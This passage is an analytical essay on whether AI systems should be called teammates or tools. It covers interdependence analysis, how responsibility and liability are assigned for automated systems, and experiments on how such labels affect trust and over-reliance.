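Lists like this give engineers little to build from, a complaint that Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) make about models of teamwork generally in *Coactive Design*. They offer a method called interdependence analysis, where interdependence means the relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies. A dependency is hard when someone cannot do the job without help, and soft when help would only let them do it better, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Their impression is that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they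 handle soft dependencies.

The designer first breaks the job into subtasks and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each one needs. The designer then names one party as the performer, treats the others as possible supporters, and gives each party a colour for each subtask. For the performer, green means able to do the subtask, yellow means not fully reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means none. For a supporter, green means that its help makes the work more efficient, yellow that its help makes the result more reliable, orange that its help is necessary, and red that it cannot help.

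Suppose a robot is searching a collapsed building for survivors while its operator sits outside at a console. The ratings in this table are invented, but they follow the method.

| Subtask | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter | What each must observe, predict and direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the rubble | Yellow: sometimes picks an unstable path | Yellow: can spot a loose slab on camera | The operator sees the path before the robot moves and can redraw it. The robot warns if the new path is too steep. |
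| Recognize a survivor | Yellow: may mistake a warm pipe for a person | Yellow: can check the image | The robot shows the heat image and how long it will wait for an answer. The operator can confirm, reject or ask for another angle. |
| Move a fallen beam | Orange: can lift only 20 kilograms | Red: cannot lift anything from the console | The robot reports that the beam is too heavy before it strains its arm. The operator can send it elsewhere. |
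| Choose the next room | Green: finds the shortest route | Green: knows where people were working | The robot shows the order it plans to follow. The operator can change it, and the robot replans around the change. |

The third row shows that this team cannot move the beam, however good the interface is. Adding a second robot that can lift the other end would create a hard dependency, and the two robots would have to predict each other's movements. The survivor row draws on Terrence Fong's 2001 work, in which a robot asked its operator questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decided for itself if no answer came in time.

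The designer then swaps the roles. If the operator steers the robot by hand, the operator is rated yellow as the performer, because a camera gives a poor sense of depth. The robot becomes the supporter, measuring distances and warning of collisions. Johnson and colleagues say that supervisory control usually stops at allocating and monitoring tasks. They want the designer to also ask how each party could help with the other's tasks. The designer needs to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen relationships require, because more information is not always better.

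Johnson's institute used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge and came first among 26 teams from eight countries, which attempted three tasks in a simulated disaster. The win is encouraging, but a competition cannot show how much of the result came from the design method and how much from the skill of the people using it.

The analysis also applies to Shneiderman's phone camera, where the software is a yellow performer of the focusing and the photographer supports it. The phone is observable and directable, yet hardly anyone calls it a teammate. Any good automation needs these properties. For a team player, they must also hold in the other direction, so the robot has to keep track of what the operator is doing and sometimes prompt or correct them.

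### Dogs and other species

The main reply to Shneiderman is that "a teammate of humans" is different from "a human teammate". McCarthy says that the first phrase describes a machine that cooperates with people on interdependent problems, that the second describes a machine as capable as a person, and that advocates of tools often confuse the two. In the forum discussion, Cooke suggests that we might do better to think of machine teammates "as members of another species". She says that calling a machine a teammate does not mean that it is humanlike or in control, and that designing it to work well with people can make it more human-centered. McNeese also says that an AI teammate "does not imply humanness", and that lacking humanness doesn't automatically make it a tool.

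Working dogs are the usual analogy. In 2016 Elizabeth Phillips and colleagues compared human-robot teams with human-animal partnerships in hunting, search and rescue, and the detection of bombs, drugs and disease. A search dog and its handler each do work the other can't. The dog detects scents the handler cannot smell, and the handler runs the search, choosing where to look and interpreting the dog's alerts.

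Johnson and colleagues use a guide dog to show how one dependency creates another. The dog helps a blind person get around, but the person now has to control where the dog goes. The dog can also direct the person, since trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command that would take their owner into traffic.

The dog analogy shows that a member of a team need not be human, equal or in charge. Whether a particular machine can do the job is a separate question, and dogs set a high standard because they read people very well. Johnson and Vera wrote in 2019 that dogs were much better teammates than the most sophisticated technology then in use, and that even a two-year-old child had amazing teaming abilities by comparison. They listed asking questions, taking instruction and giving explanations as skills uncommon in AI. That part of the comparison has dated, because chatbots now do all three, though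 an explanation helps a teammate only if it is accurate.

### Endsley, Shneiderman and McCarthy

In an email exchange that McCarthy dates to 2022, Endsley and Shneiderman differed over future machines. Endsley was open to teammate-like qualities in them, but Shneiderman did not think these should be the goal because he would rather exploit what computers do differently from people.

In McCarthy's account, critics complain that Shneiderman's usual examples, including the cameras, navigation devices and surgical robots in that exchange, are too simple. They ask how his approach would handle mentally demanding work in which many things happen at once. The objection is fair for the camera but applies less well to Shneiderman's control rooms and Mars rovers, which involve plenty of difficult, simultaneous work.

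McCarthy is only half right that advocates of tools confuse teammates with human teammates. One of his examples, Advait Sarkar, compares human-AI collaboration to a collaboration between a carpenter and a hammer, and would call an AI a collaborator only if it behaved like a human one in all important respects. Cooke rejects that standard, so her definition directly addresses his objection. But in the passage McCarthy quotes, Shneiderman complains that the metaphor "seems to encourage designers to emulate human abilities". A careful definition doesn't refute that prediction, because designers who hear "teammate" may still build a talking robot.

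McCarthy finds the teammate metaphor compelling. People have worked in teams for about 200,000 years, he says, so it is natural to assume that AI needs the same types of team skills as its human colleagues. He sees no reason why AI's present limitations should be permanent, and he expects users to treat it as a teammate whatever designers call it. But in the first argument he moves back towards the human model he had just set aside. A dog works well with people without having human team skills, and Johnson and Vera see no reason to believe that machine intelligence is converging on human intelligence.

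McCarthy borrows his method of evaluating systems from researchers who study the joint performance of people and machines. One of them, Michael Rayo, rejects both labels, "tool" and "teammate".

### The papers both sides cite

Shneiderman cites the ten challenges in his own support, as evidence of how far machines are from being effective teammates. He also cites Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), who attack the idea of full autonomy in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. Yet Woods, Bradshaw and Hoffman helped write both papers, and Bradshaw's group followed the second with a counterpart, *Seven Cardinal Virtues of Human-Machine Teamwork* (Johnson and colleagues, 2014). The seven myths are:

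1. Autonomy is a single thing that everyone understands.
2. "Levels of autonomy" are a sound scientific basis for planning research.
3. Autonomy is a component that engineers can install.
4. Autonomous systems are in fact autonomous.
5. Full autonomy would remove the need for people and machines to collaborate.
6. Autonomous machines simply replace or multiply human ability.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

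Most of the list fits Shneiderman's view, and the paper insists that only people can be held responsible for consequences. It answers the first myth by separating what a machine can do unaided (self-sufficiency) from what it is free to do (self-directedness). People overtrust a machine that is free to do more than it can handle, and underuse one that is capable but tightly restricted. Like Shneiderman's square, this distinction replaces a single scale with two axes, and self-directedness is roughly the opposite of his human-control axis.

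One teaming paper uses the early Mars rovers as its example of a machine that people underused. According to the paper, NASA did not fully trust the rovers' autonomous abilities, so it micromanaged them through a large team of engineers. Shneiderman praises the same arrangement as an example of human control. NASA had good reason for caution, since nobody could repair a rover after a mistake, but rovers on later missions did much more of their own driving.

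The sixth myth, that machines act as simple "multipliers" of human ability, is a bigger problem for Shneiderman because a multiplier is very close to what he means by a supertool. The paper argues that help of any kind changes the task. A household robot may do many things alone, but its owner now has to set goals, monitor progress and step in when something goes wrong, which takes different skills from doing the housework. This argument is closer to Andrada's criticism of supertools than to Shneiderman's case for them.

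The two camps have other common ground. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "human-centered automation", argues for making automation "more of a team player", so the two vocabularies once appeared side by side. Johnson and Vera want AI to support human abilities like an orthotic or extend them like a prosthetic, which are Shneiderman's words too. They also use the Roomba, the kind of appliance he recommends, to show that even a simple machine needs teaming. Newer models notify the owner when they finish, show which areas they cleaned and let the owner schedule the next run.

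Their best case study could also support either side. In 2002 NASA's Ames Research Center, where Vera works, added an optimizer to the planning software for the Mars Exploration Rovers. Engineers typically entered 500 to 700 activities, with as many constraints, and pressed a "Plan All" button. The optimizer produced a plan that people found almost impossible to check or modify, and the engineers nicknamed it "the blender".

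The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Interface specialists who watched them work realized that they wanted the software to respect their choices more generally, and helped develop an algorithm that improved the plan while moving activities as little as possible. The engineers could then produce plans much faster than expected, and later missions adopted the system. Johnson and Vera call this deep teaming, but Shneiderman could reasonably call it a supertool, since the users arrange the plan and the algorithm adjusts it around their choices.

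The two sides still disagree about how much a machine should do in response to the person. Shneiderman already accepts interlocks that overrule their users. Klein and colleagues would also have the machine judge from a person's pauses whether they are in trouble, and negotiate with them about goals, which a supertool doesn't need to do.

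## Does "teammate" misplace responsibility?

A machine that negotiates about goals and notices when a person is struggling is behaving like a colleague, and people expect colleagues to answer for their mistakes. Shneiderman objects that a machine can't do that. Shneiderman puts responsibility first among the differences between people and computers, which he says are "not responsible participants, neither legally nor morally", and he thinks the word "teammate" blurs the difference. He does not set his argument out step by step, but it seems to need four claims:

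1. Only people and organizations can be responsible for harm.
2. The word "teammate" suggests that the machine shares the responsibility.
3. That suggestion changes how people design the machine, supervise it or answer for what it does.
4. So designers should drop the word.

Shneiderman's conclusion covers only designers. He writes that users "should feel fine about describing their computers as teammates", which is a little odd, because if the word leads people to shift blame onto machines, a nurse who uses it should worry him as much as an engineer who does. His case therefore depends mostly on whether the word changes what designers and their employers do.

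### Who can answer for harm

Shneiderman supports the first claim with two sentences that he credits to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Both appear in a set of rules that Boden and others drafted at a British research councils' retreat in 2010. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published the rules in *Principles of robotics* (2017).

The group began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself. It objected that Asimov gave orders to robots as if they were people, while real laws have to address the humans who design, sell and use them. One of the group's own five rules is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Another is that someone must be legally responsible for every robot, and that the public should be able to find out who. The group suggested a register like the one for cars, or a searchable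 online licence naming the maker and owner. If a robot malfunctioned partly because of its design and partly because the user had modified it, the designer and user could share the fault.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a member of the group, writes in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the officials feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. She says the academics were more concerned about how eagerly people identify with machines, because a company or a government could exploit this by presenting a robot as the party responsible for harm. Bryson wants robots to be as ordinary as cars in this respect. If you find an empty car crashed into your house, you trace its owner through the number plate.

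Bryson also argues on ethical grounds that nobody should manufacture a robot that is a person, because people own the robots they build and owning a person is wrong. This is a reason not to build a machine that could bear responsibility. It does not show that such a machine is impossible, and she says the group was not trying to settle that.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List argues that an AI system could itself be held responsible. He starts from companies, which people already hold responsible although they are not human. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 and 193 people died, an inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. In List's view, the law could have held the company itself responsible.

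List argues that an entity is fit to bear responsibility if it can judge its choices as right or wrong and act on that judgment, has the information to do so, and controls what it chooses. Animals fail the first condition even though they pursue goals. Well-organized companies meet it, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments and can give reasons for what they do. He sees no reason in principle why software could not meet it too. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. Da Silva (2022) replies in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* that requiring moral agency is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality.

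List shows that "it isn't human" is not a good enough reason for the first claim. A better reason is that software can't be penalized as a company can. If a court fines a company or a regulator takes away its licence, the people who run it have a motive to change it. Software has no money to pay a fine, and if a regulator switches it off, the owner bears the loss.

Giving robots legal personality could protect their owners from liability for harm. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which governments set up to support the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, and English courts later refused to let its creditors recover from the governments because the Council was a legal person in its own right. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but Parliament had dropped the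 idea by 2020. Shneiderman is right about who can answer for harm today, but his prediction that this will remain true in every legal system is much less certain.

### Dogs, trainees and employees

Teaming researchers reply to the second claim by arguing that teams contain unequal members. A search dog belongs to its team, but its handler is still responsible for what it does. If the dog can be called a teammate, the word does not by itself imply a share of the responsibility.

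Boden's group considered dogs too but preferred cars as a model for robots, because Britain registered the keepers of cars but not the owners of dogs and cats. That contrast has since weakened. English owners must now microchip their dogs and cats and record their contact details in a database, so these pets, like cars, can be traced to a responsible person.

Trainees are a worse analogy for the teaming side. A senior surgeon answers for a trainee's operations, but the hospital can also discipline the trainee, and a trainee who hides a mistake has done something wrong. Klein and colleagues compared future machine team members to "a young child or a novice", but people blame a novice for carelessness that they would mostly excuse in a small child.

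Even if a teammate is fully responsible for a harm, that does not excuse anyone else. When an employee wrongfully harms someone in the course of their work, the employer generally has to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself, and the employee can also be liable. Each member's responsibility does not shrink as a team grows, so if two people both fail to check a parachute, each is fully to blame.

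The second claim is therefore false if it is about what "teammate" must mean. The National Academies committee's definition even includes human authority. But Shneiderman is talking about what the word suggests, and he cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that humanlike robots can create false expectations of robot responsibility. McNeese's phrase "independent of human control" could easily create the same expectation. Laboratory studies of blame can test what listeners assume, regardless of how the word is defined.

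### From "unmanned" to "remotely piloted"

To support the third claim, Shneiderman needs a case in which changing a word changed behaviour. He cites the US Air Force, which he says replaced "unmanned" with "remotely piloted" in its name for drones "so as to clarify responsibility".

Responsibility was only one of the Air Force's reasons for the change. A Reuters report quoted in Christian Fighter Pilot's *UAVs by Any Other Name* connects the change with recruiting pilots who might spend little time in a cockpit, and with telling the world that humans had "positive control". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Word Choice Matters* attributes it to too many people taking "unmanned" literally, when flying an aircraft remotely takes at least as many people as flying it from the cockpit. The linguist Zwicky (2012) noted that the Federal Aviation Administration's word "unmanned" describes the empty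 cockpit, whereas the term favoured by General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, emphasizes the trained officer directing the aircraft.

*A drone by any other name is … an RPA?* (Defense One, 2014) quotes General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who complained that "unmanned" suggested aircraft making their own decisions and carrying out strikes "without oversight by responsible human beings". He said more than 80 people were involved with each aircraft.

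Some changes did fit the new name. The Air Force created a separate training course and career field for remote pilots, with incentive pay, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. General Mark Welsh later allowed remote crews to log combat time when they fly aircraft in hostile airspace, wherever the crews are sitting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force approves RPA initiatives*. Both measures treat the person at the console as a pilot. But Air University's *18x hits major milestone command pilot rating* traces the career field to a shortage of pilots for these aircraft, which Schwartz raised in 2008, so the Air Force would have needed those pilots whatever it called the aircraft.

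The new term did not fully replace the old one either. Matisek (2017) describes the Pentagon as adopting it slowly, and Defense One found all the services, including the Air Force, still using "unmanned" in 2014.

None of this shows that calling an AI a teammate changed how any investigation, punishment or design turned out. Clear human control can make it possible to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will be. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Nobody doubted that people had flown the aircraft and approved the strike. The Air Force's inspector general found errors but no breach of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined no one.

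"Remotely piloted" can also mislead in the other direction. CNAS's *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) notes that pilots fly the Predator and the Reaper by stick and rudder, while the Global Hawk is largely automated and directed by a person with a keyboard and mouse. If a software fault caused a Global Hawk to crash, the term would draw attention to a "pilot" who may have had very little to do with it.

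### The operator as crumple zone

That pilot might become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can instead protect the technology, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had limited control over.

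One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of secondary cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Valves left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they relied on the level in a related tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

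Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish argues that the focus on the operators' mistakes hid the roles of the control room's designers, managers who had put up with the clogged pipe for weeks, and lax regulators.

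Elish's most recent case is a March 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while a safety driver sat at the wheel. When Elish wrote, the driver was facing possible charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticized Uber's safety management, and people reliably stop paying attention when their only job is to watch a machine.

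The advice to say "tool" has a serious problem, because a company that sells a highly automated product as a tool under its user's control can use that description against the user when something goes wrong. When someone misuses a hammer, we blame the person holding it. Although "teammate" might shift blame from the company to the machine, calling the product a tool might shift it to whoever was nearest, and that person can go to prison.

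Shneiderman has a partial answer. He says that companies are "morally accountable and legally liable" for their products, and he wants operators to have real control as well as the title. His example is the Mercury astronauts, who rejected early capsule designs without a window because they might have to fly the re-entry by hand. On this view, Uber's test car was a bad tool. The answer works only if companies give operators that control, which is much harder than calling a system a tool. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate the pattern, so her cases cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. They do show that the wrong party can be blamed even when no one calls the machine a teammate.

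### Harm that nobody could foresee

Elish's operators take blame that partly belongs to other people, but Andreas Matthias described cases in which he thought nobody deserves the blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by providing a manual that explains what the machine will do. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is.

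A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement, because operators can no longer rely on the manual to know what it will do. Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle, similar to Shneiderman's favourite tele-bot, that chooses its path using stored images of the ground it has covered and estimates of how hard each stretch was to cross. It drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the error came from what the vehicle learned on Mars. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child.

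Matthias also argues that machines that learn by trial and error will unavoidably make errors, so society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

Matthias's argument is weakest where it treats unpredictable behavior as uncontrolled. An owner who installs an elevator that learns by trial and error cannot know which passenger it will strand, but knows that it will sometimes strand one and controls the decision to use it anyway. List accepts that responsibility gaps are possible but denies that unpredictability alone excuses the maker. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings.

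This leaves a smaller gap: harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care and gave fair warning. Matthias notes that society already shares the cost of some accidents through taxes and insurance. A rover falling into a hole on Mars seems to be that kind of accident.

He treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look bigger than it is. Somebody can owe compensation without being to blame, and paying it doesn't tell the victim why the harm happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore split the gap into four parts: blame for the harm, the ability to explain it to those affected, the duty of officials to account for it publicly, and the duty to prevent it.

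Shneiderman could reply that designers should not build machines whose actions nobody can preview or stop. That would prevent many responsibility gaps, but it has a drawback in another of Matthias's examples, a program designed to diagnose lung cancer from microscope images in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check each result would restore human responsibility but make the program useless to the patients it is meant for.

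### Who pays

European legislators have dealt with much of this by deciding who must compensate injured people, although philosophers still disagree about who is to blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts assessing a defect must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise while it still controls the product, for instance through updates. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link.

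These rules close only part of the responsibility gap Matthias describes. The parents of the child hurt by the robot pet in his example could probably make a claim. An executive who misses a business meeting because of the learning elevator, another of his examples, could not, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data but not lost business. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

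In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have allowed courts to presume a link between a defendant's carelessness and what the AI did, and to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. People with such claims now have to rely on national law.

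Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, and the airline refused the refund. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not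 taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages.

The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that Bryson was right to worry that companies would try this defence. Calling the chatbot a teammate would not have helped Air Canada, because companies are normally responsible for what their human staff tell customers too. The word may matter more to people who never reach a tribunal. When only a few hundred dollars are at stake, many customers would accept that the chatbot had made a mistake and not pursue a claim.

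## Does "teammate" invite overtrust?

Shneiderman and his allies think the word "teammate" can lead people to trust a machine too much, as well as to blame it for mistakes. In their view, people who see a machine as a colleague may check its work less carefully than they would check a spreadsheet.

Shneiderman again draws on Lionel Robert, who, he says, warns that people misuse humanlike robots out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and form wrong beliefs about how to use them appropriately. Robert made these points in a two-page opinion paper, *The Growing Problem of Humanizing Robots* (2017). On attachment, he cites a study of military bomb disposal teams, which found that the more attached soldiers were to their robot, the less willing they were to send it into danger, although that was its job. On responsibility, he imagines a factory full of humanlike robots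 at people's former work stations, and suggests that taxpayers might then find it plausible to tax the robots as they tax people. On appropriate use, he cites a Canadian court case about a sex robot that resembled a child.

None of these three problems is overtrust. The soldiers relied on their robot too little, and Robert counts extra trust among the benefits of humanlike robots, because distrust keeps people from adopting them. He does think giving a robot the role of a co-worker humanizes it, as a face or voice does. His worries therefore apply to the label as well as the design, which helps Shneiderman's case. But only experiments can establish whether the label or the design makes people trust a machine too much.

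### How much trust is too much

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents as daily assistants, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to observe whether people take the machine's advice. Undertrust, the opposite of overtrust, means relying on a system less than its reliability warrants. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand.

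Suppose an aid gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a person working alone would get 70 right. The person's score with the aid depends on how they use it.

| What the person does | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 70 |
| Always follows the aid | 80 |
| Spots half of the aid's 20 errors and corrects them | 90 |
| Does the same, but also wrongly overrules 10 of its right answers | 80 |

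Someone who ignores the aid undertrusts it. Someone who always follows it overtrusts it if they could have spotted half the errors by looking, and they get 10 fewer answers right as a result. If they could not have spotted any, following the aid is the best they can do, as long as they remember that about one answer in five is wrong. The last row shows why telling people to be more suspicious isn't enough.

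Knowing the aid's average accuracy isn't enough either. To do better than the aid alone, a person needs some idea of which answers to doubt. Someone who hears that it is right 80 per cent of the time might follow it on 80 of 100 questions, chosen at random, and use their own judgment on the other 20. If they are right 70 per cent of the time on their own, they would get about 64 right answers from the aid and 14 from their own judgment, or 78 in total, compared with about 80 if they always followed the aid.

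The charge that "teammate" invites overtrust combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Humanlike design, such as a name, a voice or a face, makes people trust a machine more.
2. The label makes people trust it more even when nothing else about the machine changes.
3. The extra trust is more than the machine's reliability warrants.

More trust can help if people start out too wary. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI more common than over-reliance, though this varied widely by context. But in the experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users' trust correlated with their over-reliance on AI assistance at 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task, and over-reliance was worst among users who rated their trust at 9 or 10. Users with low trust rejected good advice. The researchers grouped the interactions by trust level before calculating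 the correlations, which can make a relationship look stronger than it is for individuals.

### A self-driving car with a name

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from a driving simulator. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to an ordinary car that they drove themselves, a car that controlled its own steering and speed, or a car that drove in the same way but also had a name (Iris), a gender and a human voice. During the session, everyone had an unavoidable simulated accident.

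People whose car had a name, gender and voice reported more trust in it, had a calmer heart rate during the accident, and blamed the car and "related entities" less for the crash, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*. This is good evidence that humanlike features raise trust, since the researchers assigned the cars at random and did not rely on questionnaires alone. But the three features were always combined, so the experiment cannot show the effect of a name without a voice.

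The experiment also doesn't support the third claim. The car made no driving errors, so trusting it more was not a mistake. To test for overtrust, the researchers would have needed a car that sometimes drove badly and a measure of how quickly people took over. They had a different question in mind. A General Motors grant funded the work, and in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley says that the major challenge for car makers was getting people to use self-driving cars at all.

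A humanlike machine may also lose the extra trust quickly. In McCarthy's forum discussion, Stephanie Tulk Jesso, who recommends the Waytz study, argues that people stop seeing an agent as humanlike as soon as it does something "mindless". On that view, Iris might have lost most of that extra trust the first time she missed a red light.

### Following a robot through smoke

People can, however, keep following a machine after they have seen it fail. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a robot to a meeting room, and the robot guided half of them badly. While the volunteers were in the room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then pointed toward an exit at the back of the building, although the volunteers could have left through the marked doorway they had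 come in by.

All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it guide them badly. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Eight years later, Wagner, one of the original researchers, summed up this line of work in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) by saying that people tend to overtrust robots.

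These people relied on a machine more than they had reason to, which supports part of the third claim. But the study doesn't link the overtrust to humanlike design or to the word "teammate". Every volunteer had the same robot, a wheeled machine with lit arms for pointing, and there was no comparison group that followed a flashing arrow instead. Some volunteers may also have assumed that an emergency robot knew about the fire, which would be reasonable if the building's owners had installed the robot.

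The emergency seems to have mattered a great deal. Computerworld (2016) reported that in other experiments that did not involve an emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette compared the emergency result to the way people trust their GPS, "maybe a little bit too much", and a GPS app is a supertool.

### The same AI under two names

To test the second claim, researchers have to keep the machine the same and change only what they call it. Several groups have tried this recently, with conflicting results.

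Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, asked people to imagine a working day with an AI system described as either a tool or a teammate. Across the 150 responses analysed, the description made almost no difference to how people saw the system. Both groups saw it mainly as a tool. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the average rating was 28 in the tool group and 31 in the teammate group.

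People's own view of the AI did correlate with their trust in it. Those who rated it more highly as a teammate trusted it more (r = 0.60), while ratings of it as a tool were almost unrelated to trust. But people who already trust AI may be more willing to see it as a partner.

In the last of three studies in *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students read about an AI that joined their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". This time the label changed how students saw the AI, and the "teammate" group credited it with more ability to plan and pursue goals and more capacity for feeling. Students who credited it with those abilities also tended to trust it more. But after the researchers accounted for these effects in a statistical model, the teammate label lowered students' ratings of how useful the AI would be, how easy it would be to interact with, and how much they wanted to interact with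 it. The positive and negative effects roughly cancelled out, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant for two of the three ratings.

Alexa Harris-Watson, who studies workplace psychology at Purdue, told the university's *Teammate or tool?* that the label could backfire by making people resist the AI or feel that their organization is devaluing them, which might explain the negative effect. Such reactions would push people toward undertrust, the opposite of what Shneiderman fears. But both experiments asked people for opinions about imaginary systems. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so neither experiment could detect over-reliance.

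In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in human resources or finance 20 minutes each to review up to five documents with errors planted in them. The researchers told some managers that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, and others that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them. A third group heard that a human employee named Alex had written the drafts. All three groups reviewed the same documents. The analysis covered 813 managers, and the experiment took place in January 2026, according to the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

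On average across all the managers, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The researchers then looked separately at managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart, about 23 per cent of those originally surveyed.

| | All managers: tool | All managers: change with "AI employee" | AI on the chart: tool | AI on the chart: change with "AI employee" |
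|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (out of 100) | 48 | −0.4 | 44 | −7 |
| Asked for another review, at a possible cost | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The review score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. In organizations with AI on the organization chart, managers did worse on both measures when they thought an AI employee had written the document. They did not do worse when they thought the writer was a human employee, so the word "employee" alone cannot explain the result.

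Some press coverage went further than the results. Fortune (2026) reported that the practice was making human employees worse at their jobs, but most managers in the experiment barely changed. The result for the subgroup from organizations with AI on the chart is plausible, since a label may mean more to people who already see it used at work, and the researchers found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not explain it. But the subgroup was small. If its 23 per cent share held in the final sample, only about 60 of its members saw each version.

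The versions also differed in more than the label. In the tool version, the finance managers' instructions said that they had "recently started using" the AI tool. In the other, ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months, and a manager could reasonably expect fewer mistakes from a system that had been in use that long. The managers in the tool version had also written the drafts themselves, using the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had written its drafts for them. The experiment therefore cannot isolate the effect of the label, though changing all of these things together may be closer to what companies do when they introduce an "AI employee".

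Even where the label had an effect, the behaviour doesn't look much like overtrust. A manager who trusted ALEX-3 too much would have flagged fewer problems and approved the documents, but these managers flagged a larger share of things that were not errors and asked for another review more often, although they lost money if it was unnecessary. They seem to have put less care into the job and passed it on to someone else. Wiles also explains the effect in terms of responsibility. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may eventually decide that Steve made the mistake. This is better evidence for Shneiderman's argument about responsibility than for his argument about trust.

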